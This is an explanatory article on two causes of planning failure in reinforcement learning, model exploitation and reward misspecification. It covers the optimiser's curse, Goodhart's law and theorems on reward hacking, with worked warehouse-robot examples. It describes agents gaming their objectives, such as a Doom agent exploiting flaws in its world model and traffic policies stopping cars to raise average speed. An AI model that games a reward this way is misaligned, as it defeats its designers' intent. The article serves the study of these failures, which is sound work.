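# Model exploitation and reward misspecification: wrong beliefs and wrong objectives as causes of failure

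## What are model exploitation and reward misspecification?

Model exploitation and reward misspecification are two reasons why an agent that plans ahead can choose a bad plan. In model exploitation, the agent has the right objective but an inaccurate model of the world, and it chooses a plan that succeeds only in that model. In reward misspecification, the model is accurate but the objective is wrong, so the plan works as predicted but achieves something the designers did not want. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a reward function assigns to each situation and action. The two failures can cause the same damage. If a robot breaks the goods it carries, it may have wrongly predicted that they would not break, or it may have predicted the breakage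 correctly but had an objective that gave breakage no weight.

### How a planning agent chooses

These agents choose plans by simulating them. Each agent has a world model, a learned predictor (often a neural network) of what happens after each action. To judge a plan, the agent starts the world model in the present situation, feeds in the plan's first action, and gets a predicted next situation. It then feeds in the plan's action for that situation and repeats the process for a set number of steps. One such simulated run is called a rollout. The reward function scores every step, and the agent adds up the scores. After many rollouts of many plans, it keeps the plan with the highest total. A plan here is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, which researchers call a policy and write as π.

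Designs differ in when the search happens. The planner in *Dream-MPC* (2026) optimises a sequence of actions inside its world model, acts, and plans again at the next step. Other systems train a policy on simulated experience before using it in the real environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, treats both designs as open to model exploitation because both rely on the model's predictions about situations that the plan itself brings about. The model is learned from records of real behaviour. *When to Trust Your Model*, by Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), analyses a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, adds the results to its data, refits the model, improves its policy inside the refitted model, then repeats the process.

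A few symbols make the two failures easy to separate. T stands for the true transition model, the probabilities of what happens next after each action, and T̂ for the agent's learned version. R is the stated reward, the function that the agent actually maximises. U is the intended reward, the function that would score outcomes as the designers want; usually nobody has written it down. J is the expected total reward of a plan:

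J(π; T, R) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here π picks the actions a, T produces the situations s, E averages over chance, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Every plan then has three values:

- its predicted value, J(π; T̂, R), which is what it earns under the stated reward in the learned model;
- its realised value, J(π; T, R), which is what it earns under the stated reward in the real world;
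- its intended value, J(π; T, U), which is what it earns under the intended reward in the real world.

Before acting, the agent can compute only the predicted value of each plan, and it picks the plan with the highest one, but the designers want the plan with the highest intended value. The predicted value differs from the intended value in using T̂ instead of T and R instead of U.

This distinction assumes that the reward function is outside the world model. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) make the same assumption in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, where they treat the reward as known and the transitions as unknown. Janner and colleagues instead use one network to predict both rewards and transitions. A reward model trained on human judgements makes the distinction even less clear, because it is a learned predictor that serves as the objective.

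### Four combinations of model and objective

A model can be right or wrong, and so can an objective, which gives four combinations.

| | Stated reward ranks plans as intended | Stated reward ranks plans wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate world model** | The agent picks the best plan it can find | Reward misspecification |
| **Inaccurate world model** | Model exploitation can occur | Both errors are present, and they may add up or mask each other |

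Model exploitation means choosing a plan because the world model wrongly predicts that it will do well under the stated reward. According to *RENEW* (2026), a policy optimised inside an imperfect model can find transitions that the model misestimates and use them to reach high returns that do not carry over to the true environment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists model exploitation among the main limitations of planning with learned models and warns of catastrophic failures.

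Model exploitation requires both an error that makes some plan look better than it is and a search that finds that plan. Every learned model contains errors, but many do not lead to exploitation. Janner and colleagues took a policy trained on short rollouts for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that its returns in the model closely tracked its returns in the real task. Across their other tasks, the model tended, if anything, to underestimate real returns. An underestimate can make an agent miss a good plan, but it does not draw the agent towards a bad one. *Dream-MPC* likewise reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, and attributes this to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step.

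Reward misspecification is a difference between the stated and the intended reward that changes which plans rank best. Doubling every reward, for example, is not misspecification, because the ranking of plans and the agent's behavior stay the same. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the harmful differences into three types. In misweighting, the stated reward contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. In ontological misspecification, it uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as average vehicle speed for absence of congestion. In misspecification of scope, it measures the right thing over too small an area, such as traffic on the highways only, so that congestion moves to side streets. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards of these types for four simulated tasks, and five of the nine led to a fall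 in the intended reward.

Two related terms describe the resulting behaviour. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated reward while doing badly on the intended one. Specification gaming means meeting an objective as literally stated without achieving its purpose, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. An agent that has no world model and learns purely by trial and error can do either, whereas model exploitation requires a world model.

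### The warehouse robot

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two failures differ. A warehouse robot has three plans for fetching goods. Plan A takes a longer route along a dry aisle. Plan B takes a shortcut across a wet floor at walking pace, and Plan C takes the same shortcut at full speed. The designers want the robot to maximize speed minus breakage.

| Plan | Speed score | Breakage | Intended value |
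|---|---|---|---|
| A: dry aisle | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B: wet short cut, walking pace | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| C: wet short cut, full speed | 20 | 50 | −30 |

Suppose to begin with that the robot's search turns up only A and B.

Case 1 is an example of model exploitation, where the reward is right but the model is wrong. The robot maximises speed minus breakage, but its world model predicts no breakage on the wet floor. Plan A has a predicted value of 10 and plan B has 15, so the robot chooses B. The goods break and the realised value is 4, so the designers lose 6 compared with plan A.

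In case 2, the world model is right but the reward is wrong. The model predicts breakage of 11 on plan B, but the stated reward counts only speed, so plan B again beats plan A by 15 to 10 and the robot takes it. The realised value is 15, as predicted, but the intended value is 4, and the designers again lose 6.

The two robots compute the same scores, make the same choice and do the same damage on the first trip, but they behave differently afterwards. In case 1 the model predicted a score of 15 and the robot received 4. Once the robot adds the trip to its data and refits its model, plan B's predicted score drops to 4 and the robot switches to plan A. Robot engineers use this remedy in practice. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting more real data and retraining whenever an agent exploits an inaccurate model. In case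 2 the model correctly predicted the broken goods, so refitting it changes nothing. Plan B still scores 15, and the robot chooses it on every trip until somebody rewrites the reward.

The size of the error matters as well as its kind. If the stated reward in case 2 counted breakage at half weight, plan B would score 15 − 5.5 = 9.5 and the robot would choose A. It would choose B only if the weight on breakage were below 5/11, or about 45 per cent. The same threshold applies in case 1 to the share of breakage that the model predicts. In Pan and colleagues' scheme, a reward that underweights breakage is a case of misweighting. They call a reward that omits a term entirely ontological (their example is a pandemic policy scored without regard to political cost), though this could also be described as a weight of zero.

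### Documented cases and the history of the term

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) report a well-known counterpart of case 1 in *World Models*. Their agent had to survive in a scenario built on the video game Doom while monsters across the room threw fireballs, and its reward was the number of time steps it stayed alive. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict the next moment, including whether the agent would die in it. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside that network. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts, or that put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

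Ha and Schmidhuber could vary the randomness of the network's predictions through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 in simulation, but only 193 in the real game, where random play lasted 210. At 1.15, it survived 918 steps in simulation and 1,092 in the game, well above the 750 needed to solve the task. The objective was survival time throughout, so the collapse at low temperature must come from the model. At the lowest setting, though, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the model predicted long survival for every plan. The fireball trick is a clearer example of exploitation because the search had to find the flaw.

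Pan and colleagues give an example of case 2, a traffic simulation in which a learned policy controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Small policy networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the stopped cars stayed on the ramp. The policy was trained and run in the same simulator, so a false model of traffic can't explain the failure.

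Researchers observed model exploitation before they had a name for it. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1996), Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points from a simulated cart balancing a pole and gave the planner a fixed cost function. The planner dropped the pole on longer journeys because the best path in the model ran far from the data. (The title refers to a designer exploiting uncertainty estimates, not to an agent exploiting errors.) In *PILCO* (2011), Deisenroth and Rasmussen described "model bias", the unexamined assumption that the learned model resembles reality closely enough, even though its predictions far from the data are arbitrary and fully confident. By 2018, Kurutach and colleagues had described policies that "exploit" regions with too little data and linked this to model bias, while Ha and Schmidhuber had called their world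 model "exploitable". Janner and colleagues put "model exploitation" in quotation marks as a challenge that others had already raised, and a year later the term appeared in a section heading of *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, traces much of this history and adds a formal definition, in which the learned and the true model rank some pair of plans in opposite orders.

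### Search and knowledge

Now suppose the designers give the robot a faster processor before it has made any trips, so that it compares more plans and finds plan C. The model in case 1 still predicts no breakage and the reward in case 2 still ignores it, so C scores 20 in both cases and the robot chooses it. C's intended value is −30, so the loss against plan A grows from 6 to 40, although neither the model nor the reward has become any worse.

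In case 1 this lasts until data correct the model's prediction for the plan the robot would choose. Suppose the robot has already tried plan B and learned that walking pace on the wet floor causes breakage of 11. If its model applies that figure to full speed as well, plan C has a predicted value of 9 and the robot stays with A. If the model treats full speed as a new situation, C keeps its predicted value of 20, and the robot has to break a second load of goods before it learns. In case 2 neither trip teaches the robot anything that would change its choice.

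"Capability" therefore covers two things. Search is the number of plans an agent can find and compare, which can increase with more computing time, a larger policy network or finer control over its actions. Knowledge is the accuracy of the agent's world model, which improves with better sensors and more data. More search caused the harm in both case 1 and case 2, but more knowledge fixes only case 1. Much of the literature doesn't separate the two. Pan and colleagues, for example, define "optimization power" as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and say it depends on factors including the size of the network, the length of training, the available actions and what the agent can observe. But what the agent can observe is at least partly a matter of knowledge.

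The distinction is most important when both the model and the reward are wrong. In case 3, the stated reward again counts speed and omits breakage. The robot knows about all three plans, and its model correctly predicts the breakage on each. But the model also includes a nonexistent safety cut-off that would stop the robot at full speed, so that plan C would score 0. The predicted values are 10 for A, 15 for B and 0 for C, and the robot chooses B, at a loss of 6. This is not model exploitation, because B earns exactly what the model predicted under the stated reward, and the false belief is about C, which the robot rejects.

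Now the engineers improve the world model, and the robot learns that nothing will stop it at full speed. Plan C rises to a predicted value of 20, the robot takes it, and the loss goes from 6 to 40. The robot's search did not change. Its false belief in a cut-off had kept it from choosing the plan that its faulty reward favored, and the more accurate model corrected that belief. An experiment by Pan and colleagues gives weak evidence of the same effect. They gave a simulated pandemic policymaker, whose stated reward ignored political cost, more test results about the spread of infection. The stated reward stayed about the same, and the reward that included political cost fell slightly.

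## How does searching for the best plan enlarge each error?

An agent that picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Each score combines the plan's true value with an error, so a plan can rank first because it is good, because its score is an overestimate, or for both reasons. The more plans the agent compares, the larger the biggest overestimate is likely to be. This applies to errors in both the world model and the stated reward.

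### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an analyst compares three investments that are all worth zero. Her estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but she chooses the investment with the highest estimate, and the highest of three such estimates averages 0.85. She therefore overestimates the value of her chosen investment by 0.85 on average.

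The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints their figures, in which the average overestimate of the winner rises to 1.03 standard deviations of the errors with four options and 1.54 with ten. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* provides a formula that gives 2.51 for 100 options. The growth slows quickly, and even with ten billion options the figure is only about 6.45. The average overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation, so errors twenty times as large make it twenty times as large.

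Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that, when estimates are unbiased, the chosen option's overestimate is at least zero on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, because the option with the highest estimate is chosen, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overestimate averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and it is identified by its true value, not its estimate.

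Errors that all the options share do not have this effect. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the winner's estimate is too high on average. If the two errors always match, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. For a planning agent, the bias comes from errors that differ from plan to plan.

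### Disappointment and loss

The analyst with three worthless investments was disappointed, but she lost nothing by her choice, since the other two were worthless as well. Disappointment is the prediction minus the result. Loss is the value of the best available option minus the result. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two for experiments in which a firm tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best average. They connect them with an identity, which in the terms used here reads:

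loss = disappointment − (prediction for the chosen option − true value of the best option)

For the three investments, this gives 0.85 − 0.85 = 0. The warehouse robot with the faulty world model (case 1) expected 15 and received 4 when it could have had 10, so the result is 11 − 5 = 6.

Disappointment and loss can move in opposite directions. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, again with errors of standard deviation 1. When the spacing is 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper printed 0.22 because of a simulation error), and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. Each wrong choice is worth 1 or 2 less than the best option, so her average loss is between 0.27 and 0.54. When the spacing is 3, disappointment falls to 0.07 and she is right 98 per cent of the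 time, so her average loss is at most about 0.12. As the options move apart, disappointment falls steadily, while loss rises from zero and then falls.

Real options usually differ by amounts that nobody knows in advance. Suppose their true values also come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent error of the same size. The averages then follow from the figures above:

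| Options compared | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Best true value | Disappointment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |

More search increases both the disappointment and the loss here, but the analyst still ends up with a better option each time. Her loss grows because the best available option improves by more than the one she picks. The optimiser's curse therefore does not by itself explain why a faster processor made the warehouse robot worse off in absolute terms. For that to happen, the newly found plans must be worse than the old ones or more badly misjudged, and the robot's plan C was both.

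### Correcting the estimates by shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and not as the value itself. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their procedure. The analyst first writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values before she has seen any estimates, and a noise model, which describes how far estimates stray from true values. She then uses Bayes' rule to combine them with the estimates, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance σ², the corrected value of an estimate V is:

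corrected value = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

When there is noise, the fraction in brackets is below 1, so every estimate moves towards the prior mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the table above, the two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. With ten options, the winner's average estimate shrinks from 2.18 to 1.09, which equals its average true value, so the expected disappointment is zero.

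The original estimates are unbiased only given the true values, which the analyst doesn't know. The correction works because it uses the average true value given all the estimates she has seen. Those estimates already determine which option wins, so she learns nothing more from finding out that an option won.

The loss of 0.45 remains, however, because halving every estimate leaves the same option on top. Berman and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the uncorrected averages did well at minimising loss, even where other methods better predicted the winner's performance.

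Shrinkage changes the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box gives its exact contents, 50 coins. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60. All nine boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets 15 fewer coins than expected and 5 fewer than the first box holds. The nine labels vary only slightly more than they would from the dice alone, which suggests that the contents hardly differ. With a prior estimated from those labels, the formula shrinks the 60 to about 49, which makes the first box the better choice.

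Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the options themselves. But the prior is hard to get right. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so than usual after winners have been selected.

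The noise model can also be wrong, because a learned model's errors need not behave like noise. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities, with no assignment able to raise employment above what random assignment achieved. They then applied a published method that fits a model to past outcomes, uses the model to choose assignments, and uses the model's predictions to estimate the gain. The method produced a spurious estimated gain of around 60 per cent.

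A common precaution is to choose with one model and evaluate the choice with a second, fitted on separate data. This works against random noise, because the second model will not repeat the first one's random errors. Bastani and colleagues prove that it can fail when the errors are systematic. Their example is regularisation, a standard technique that keeps a model from overfitting by pulling its estimates towards zero, most strongly where data are sparse. Two models regularised in the same way make the same mistakes. These mistakes are small on past data, but a new policy can move decisions into the sparse regions, where the mistakes are large. A planner that uses a world model faces much the same problem. If its designers judge the noise by how much the model's predictions change between batches of data, they may find very little and so shrink the estimates far too little.

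Shrinkage does nothing when the agent treats its reward as certain. The noise variance σ² is then zero, so the fraction in the formula is 1 and every score stays the same. The warehouse robot in case 2 received exactly the score it expected, so there was no overestimate to correct. The designers could treat their stated reward as a noisy estimate of what they intended. But to change the robot's choice, they would have to treat the wet floor's score as less reliable than the dry aisle's, and designers who knew that could have added breakage to the reward instead.

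### Dividing the loss into five parts

Errors in the model and in the reward can both contribute to a single loss, and simple algebra separates their contributions. Let π* be the plan with the highest intended value among those the agent can find, and let π̂ be the plan it chooses, the one with the highest predicted value. The designers' loss is J(π*; T, U) − J(π̂; T, U). Adding and subtracting the realised and predicted values of both plans splits this loss into a sum of five differences. The last two columns give the figures for the warehouse robot when it can find only plans A and B, so π* is the dry aisle and π̂ is the wet floor at walking pace.

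| Term | Difference | Meaning | Case 1: wrong model | Case 2: wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J(π*; T, U) − J(π*; T, R) | Intended minus realised value of the best plan | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | J(π*; T, R) − J(π*; T̂, R) | Realised minus predicted value of the best plan | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | J(π*; T̂, R) − J(π̂; T̂, R) | Predicted value of the best plan minus that of the chosen plan | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | J(π̂; T̂, R) − J(π̂; T, R) | Predicted minus realised value of the chosen plan | 11 | 0 |
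| 5 | J(π̂; T, R) − J(π̂; T, U) | Realised minus intended value of the chosen plan | 0 | 11 |
| | | **Total loss** | **6** | **6** |

If the search finds the maximum, term 3 is never positive, because π̂ has the highest predicted value. If the search stops earlier, term 3 can be positive, in which case it measures a failure of search. Term 4 is the model-exploitation term and equals the disappointment. Term 5 is the misspecification term. When the stated reward is correct, terms 1 and 5 are zero and the equation reduces to the identity of Berman and colleagues, where terms 2 and 3 together are the part in brackets.

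The predicted value of any plan equals its intended value plus terms 4 and 5 calculated for that plan. An agent that maximises predicted value therefore favours plans that are good, plans that the model overrates and plans that the stated reward overrates, and it cannot tell them apart. When the faster processor finds plan C, term 3 goes from −5 to −10, and term 4 in case 1 or term 5 in case 2 rises from 11 to 50, so the loss is 40 in both cases.

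Terms 1 and 2 cover errors about the plan the agent should have chosen. Suppose the robot's reward is correct and its model predicts the wet floor accurately but wrongly predicts breakage of 8 in the dry aisle. The predicted values are then 2 for plan A and 4 for plan B, so the robot takes B. Term 2 is 8, term 3 is −2, term 4 is zero, and the loss is again 6. As in case 3, the false belief is about the plan the robot rejected, so this is not model exploitation.

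Terms 1 and 5 of the division depend on the scale and zero point of the stated reward. If the designers in case 2 added a bonus of 100 to every plan, term 5 would rise to 111 and term 1 would fall to −100, but the robot would behave as before. The bonus is an error shared by every plan, so it cancels when plans are compared, as the matched errors do in Smith and Winkler's example. Unless R and U share a scale and a zero point, only the sum of terms 1 and 5 is meaningful.

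The order of the steps also matters when the model and the reward are both wrong. For example, a robot's model may predict no breakage while its reward ignores breakage. The robot predicts a speed score of 15 on the wet floor and gets it, so term 4 is zero and term 5 is 11. If we had replaced the stated reward with the intended one before we replaced the learned model with the true one, we would have attributed the whole 11 to the model. The table's order matches the definition of model exploitation as a wrong prediction about the stated reward, so a false belief about something the reward ignores does not count.

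### Optimising a wrong reward in a known world

Search can do harm on the reward side even when the errors are not random. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that know the transitions exactly, so terms 2 and 4 are zero and any harm must come from the reward. It examines a pattern in which optimising the stated reward (the proxy) at first raises the intended reward (the true reward) and later lowers it. The paper connects this pattern with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

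Their explanation is geometric. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less according to the discount factor. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of situation and action. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that pair, so a reward function defines a direction in the space, and policies further along it earn more. The transitions determine which points policies can reach. These points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random.

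An optimiser that climbs as steeply as possible starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. At first, this also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it can only continue along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

An invented two-dimensional example shows the turn. Let x and y be how much more a policy does of each of two activities than the starting policy does. The true reward is x, and the proxy is 0.6x + 0.8y, so the angle between them is 53 degrees. The possible policies are limited to x + y/2 ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1.6.

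| Stage | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path hits the face | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The optimiser can increase both activities until it reaches the face. After that, it has to give up x to get more y, and this trade raises the proxy.

To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random transition tables with up to 512 situations. In each they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and mixed the two in varying proportions to get proxies that were closer to or further from the true reward. They optimised each proxy more and more strongly. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

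That figure is hard to apply to real systems, because people do not write reward functions at random and the count includes drops of any size. It also understates the harm in one respect, because even in a run without a drop, the true reward may level off far below the best value a policy could reach.

The geometry also suggests when to stop. Each time the path meets a new face, the proxy rises more slowly for the distance travelled, because the path has turned further away from the proxy's direction. Suppose the designers know that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step is safe for every reward within that angle as long as the proxy rises fast enough, and that the optimiser should stop before the first step for which:

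(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy)

Here the length of the proxy is the fastest rate at which its value can rise. In the two-dimensional example this length is 1, but the proxy gains only 0.45 per unit of distance along the face. With θ set at 53 degrees, sin θ is 0.8, so the rule stops the optimiser at the face, where the true reward is 0.6.

The rule prevented a drop in all their experiments, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the kind of world and its size. It gives up reward because it guards against every reward within the angle, though only one of them is the true reward. If the true reward in the example had increased with y instead of x, it would have been at 37 degrees to the proxy, well within the limit. Sliding along the face would then have doubled it from 0.8 to 1.6, but the rule would still have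 stopped at 0.8.

The designers must also estimate θ, which they cannot work out from the proxy or even from perfect knowledge of the world. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward or, for a reward learned from data, from the learning method and the amount of data. Overestimating θ makes the optimiser stop too early, while underestimating it can remove the protection altogether. In the example, setting θ to 20 degrees makes sin θ 0.34, so the rule allows the slide along the face and the true reward falls to 0.2, as it would with no rule.

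## Are the two failures mathematically the same?

The two failures are partly the same mathematically. In both, the agent scores one plan above another when the designers' intended values rank them the other way, and a single theorem shows that such reversals almost always exist when the model or the reward is imperfect. But rewards and transitions affect a plan's value in different ways, so some results about one do not hold for the other.

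### A shared definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, in the same environment. They call the pair hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that:

J(π; T, R₁) > J(π′; T, R₁) and J(π; T, R₂) < J(π′; T, R₂)

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the stated reward (the proxy) counts only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms and the true reward ranks them the other way round. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts. Unhackability rules out reversals but allows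 ties, so the robot may still skip the kitchen, which doesn't affect its proxy score.

Small changes in the true values can make a proxy hackable. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each room cleaned, while the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. This pair of reward functions is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the kitchen alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning two rooms than one.

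*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to transition models. The reward R stays fixed, and two models T₁ and T₂ are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies:

J(π; T₁, R) > J(π′; T₁, R) and J(π; T₂, R) < J(π′; T₂, R)

The paper calls either kind of reversal a value inversion. In both cases, the warehouse robot scores plan B above plan A although A is worth more. The inversion is between the true and learned models in case 1, and between the intended and stated rewards in case 2.

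Here, "exploitable" covers both choosing a plan that the model overrates and the robot's false belief about breakage in the dry aisle, even though that model's evaluation of plan B was correct.

### Why inversions are hard to avoid

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* concerns two value functions that may differ in their rewards or transition models. It assumes that neither is trivial (giving every policy the same value) and that they are not equivalent (ranking all policies in the same order). If the set of policies contains an open subset, the two functions must have an inversion somewhere in the set. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without taking the policy out of the set. The set of all policies that may act at random meets this condition, but a list of three fixed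 plans does not.

A hypothetical variation on the warehouse robot example shows why randomness matters. In it, the robot's world model predicts breakage of 20 for plan C, when the true figure is 50, but is right about everything else.

| Plan | True value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| A: dry aisle | 10 | 10 |
| B: wet short cut, walking pace | 4 | 4 |
| C: wet short cut, full speed | −30 | 0 |
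| Lottery: A with probability 0.6, otherwise C | −6 | 6 |

The model ranks plans A, B and C correctly. But once the robot can also choose by lottery, the model ranks the lottery above plan B, when in reality it is worse. An accurate model would give the same figures if the stated reward capped the penalty for breakage at 20.

Skalse and colleagues use a lottery between the best and the worst policy to prove the result for policies that can depend on the past. The argument does not work for stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. With memory, a robot in a corridor can toss a coin once and keep walking left or right, but with a stationary policy it has to toss again at every step.

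The proof for stationary policies uses gradients. A stationary policy is a list of action probabilities, so it can be treated as a point in a space. At that point, each value function has a gradient, which is the direction in which value rises fastest. If the two functions' gradients point in different directions, some direction raises one value and lowers the other. Small steps in that direction and in the opposite one give two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders.

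The slide along the face in the earlier Goodhart example was a move of this kind, because it raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues note that if the angle between two rewards is measured without the differences that no policy can affect, it is zero only when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. The two functions must then be equivalent, which the theorem has already excluded. Value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients are parallel in one region, they are parallel everywhere. A path along which the first value stays constant connects any two policies with the same first value. Because the gradients are parallel, the second value also stays constant along that path. The second value therefore depends only on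 the first, and it rises whenever the first does.

Skalse and colleagues show that, for rewards, inversions exist even among policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best, and among policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets contain open subsets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends this result to models. A training method therefore can't rule out inversions just by avoiding poor or very random policies. How much the designers can lose from an inversion among near-optimal policies depends on whether "near-optimal" is judged by intended value or by the agent's own scores. If all the policies are within a margin of the best by intended value, the loss is at most that margin. But an agent can check only its own scores, and a plan with a nearly perfect score may have a very low intended value.

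### Where rewards and transitions differ

A policy's value is linear in the reward because it is a sum of rewards weighted by discounted visit frequencies. Averaging two reward functions therefore gives every policy the average of its values under the two.

Value is not linear in the transition probabilities. Suppose a machine earns 1 for every step it runs, never restarts after a breakdown, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it never breaks down, it is worth 10. If it always breaks down after its first step, it is worth 1. With a 50 per cent chance of breakdown at each step, it is worth about 1.8, far below 5.5, the average of those two values, because a long run requires the machine to survive many steps in a row. Because of this nonlinearity, the linear algebra that Skalse and colleagues used for rewards did not carry over to models, and the later theorem needed a different proof.

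Reward functions are also less constrained than transition models. Rewards can be any numbers, so every reward function has a negative that reverses all its strict preferences. A transition model has no such opposite because its probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every exploitable pair of models yields a hackable pair of rewards. Suppose that under reward R, policy π scores higher than π′ in the true model but lower in the learned model. The proof defines a new reward R′ in the true model. For each situation and action, R′ is how often π′ takes that action there minus how often π does. Under R′, π′ beats π by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is positive. R and R′ are therefore hackable, because they rank the two policies in opposite orders in the true model.

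This result is weaker than it sounds, because the negative of R would reverse the same pair. The proof uses the exploitable models only to obtain a pair of policies that R does not rank equally. R′ also need not match the learned model's ranking of any other policies, so it may not lead an agent to the same policy as the false belief would.

The converse is false. Let R give a reward of 1 for pressing a left button and R′ give a reward of 1 for pressing a right button, in every situation. With a discount factor of 0.9, always pressing left earns 10 under R and 0 under R′, while always pressing right earns 0 under R and 10 under R′. The rewards are hackable, but no transition model can reverse either ranking, because neither the rewards nor the two policies depend on which situation comes next. Transitions would matter for a policy that pressed left in some situations and right in others.

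### Finite lists of plans

The main theorem does not cover a planner that compares a fixed list of plans. For finite lists, Skalse and colleagues state that any reward function has another that is non-trivial, not equivalent to it, and unhackable with respect to it, as long as at least two policies on the list behave differently.

Their proof gradually changes the original reward into one that reverses some of its preferences. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that no longer distinguishes some policies but reverses none of the original preferences. Small environments allow few such ties. In one with two situations, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions could produce only 12 of the 24 possible orderings. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies could be tied without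 making all four equal.

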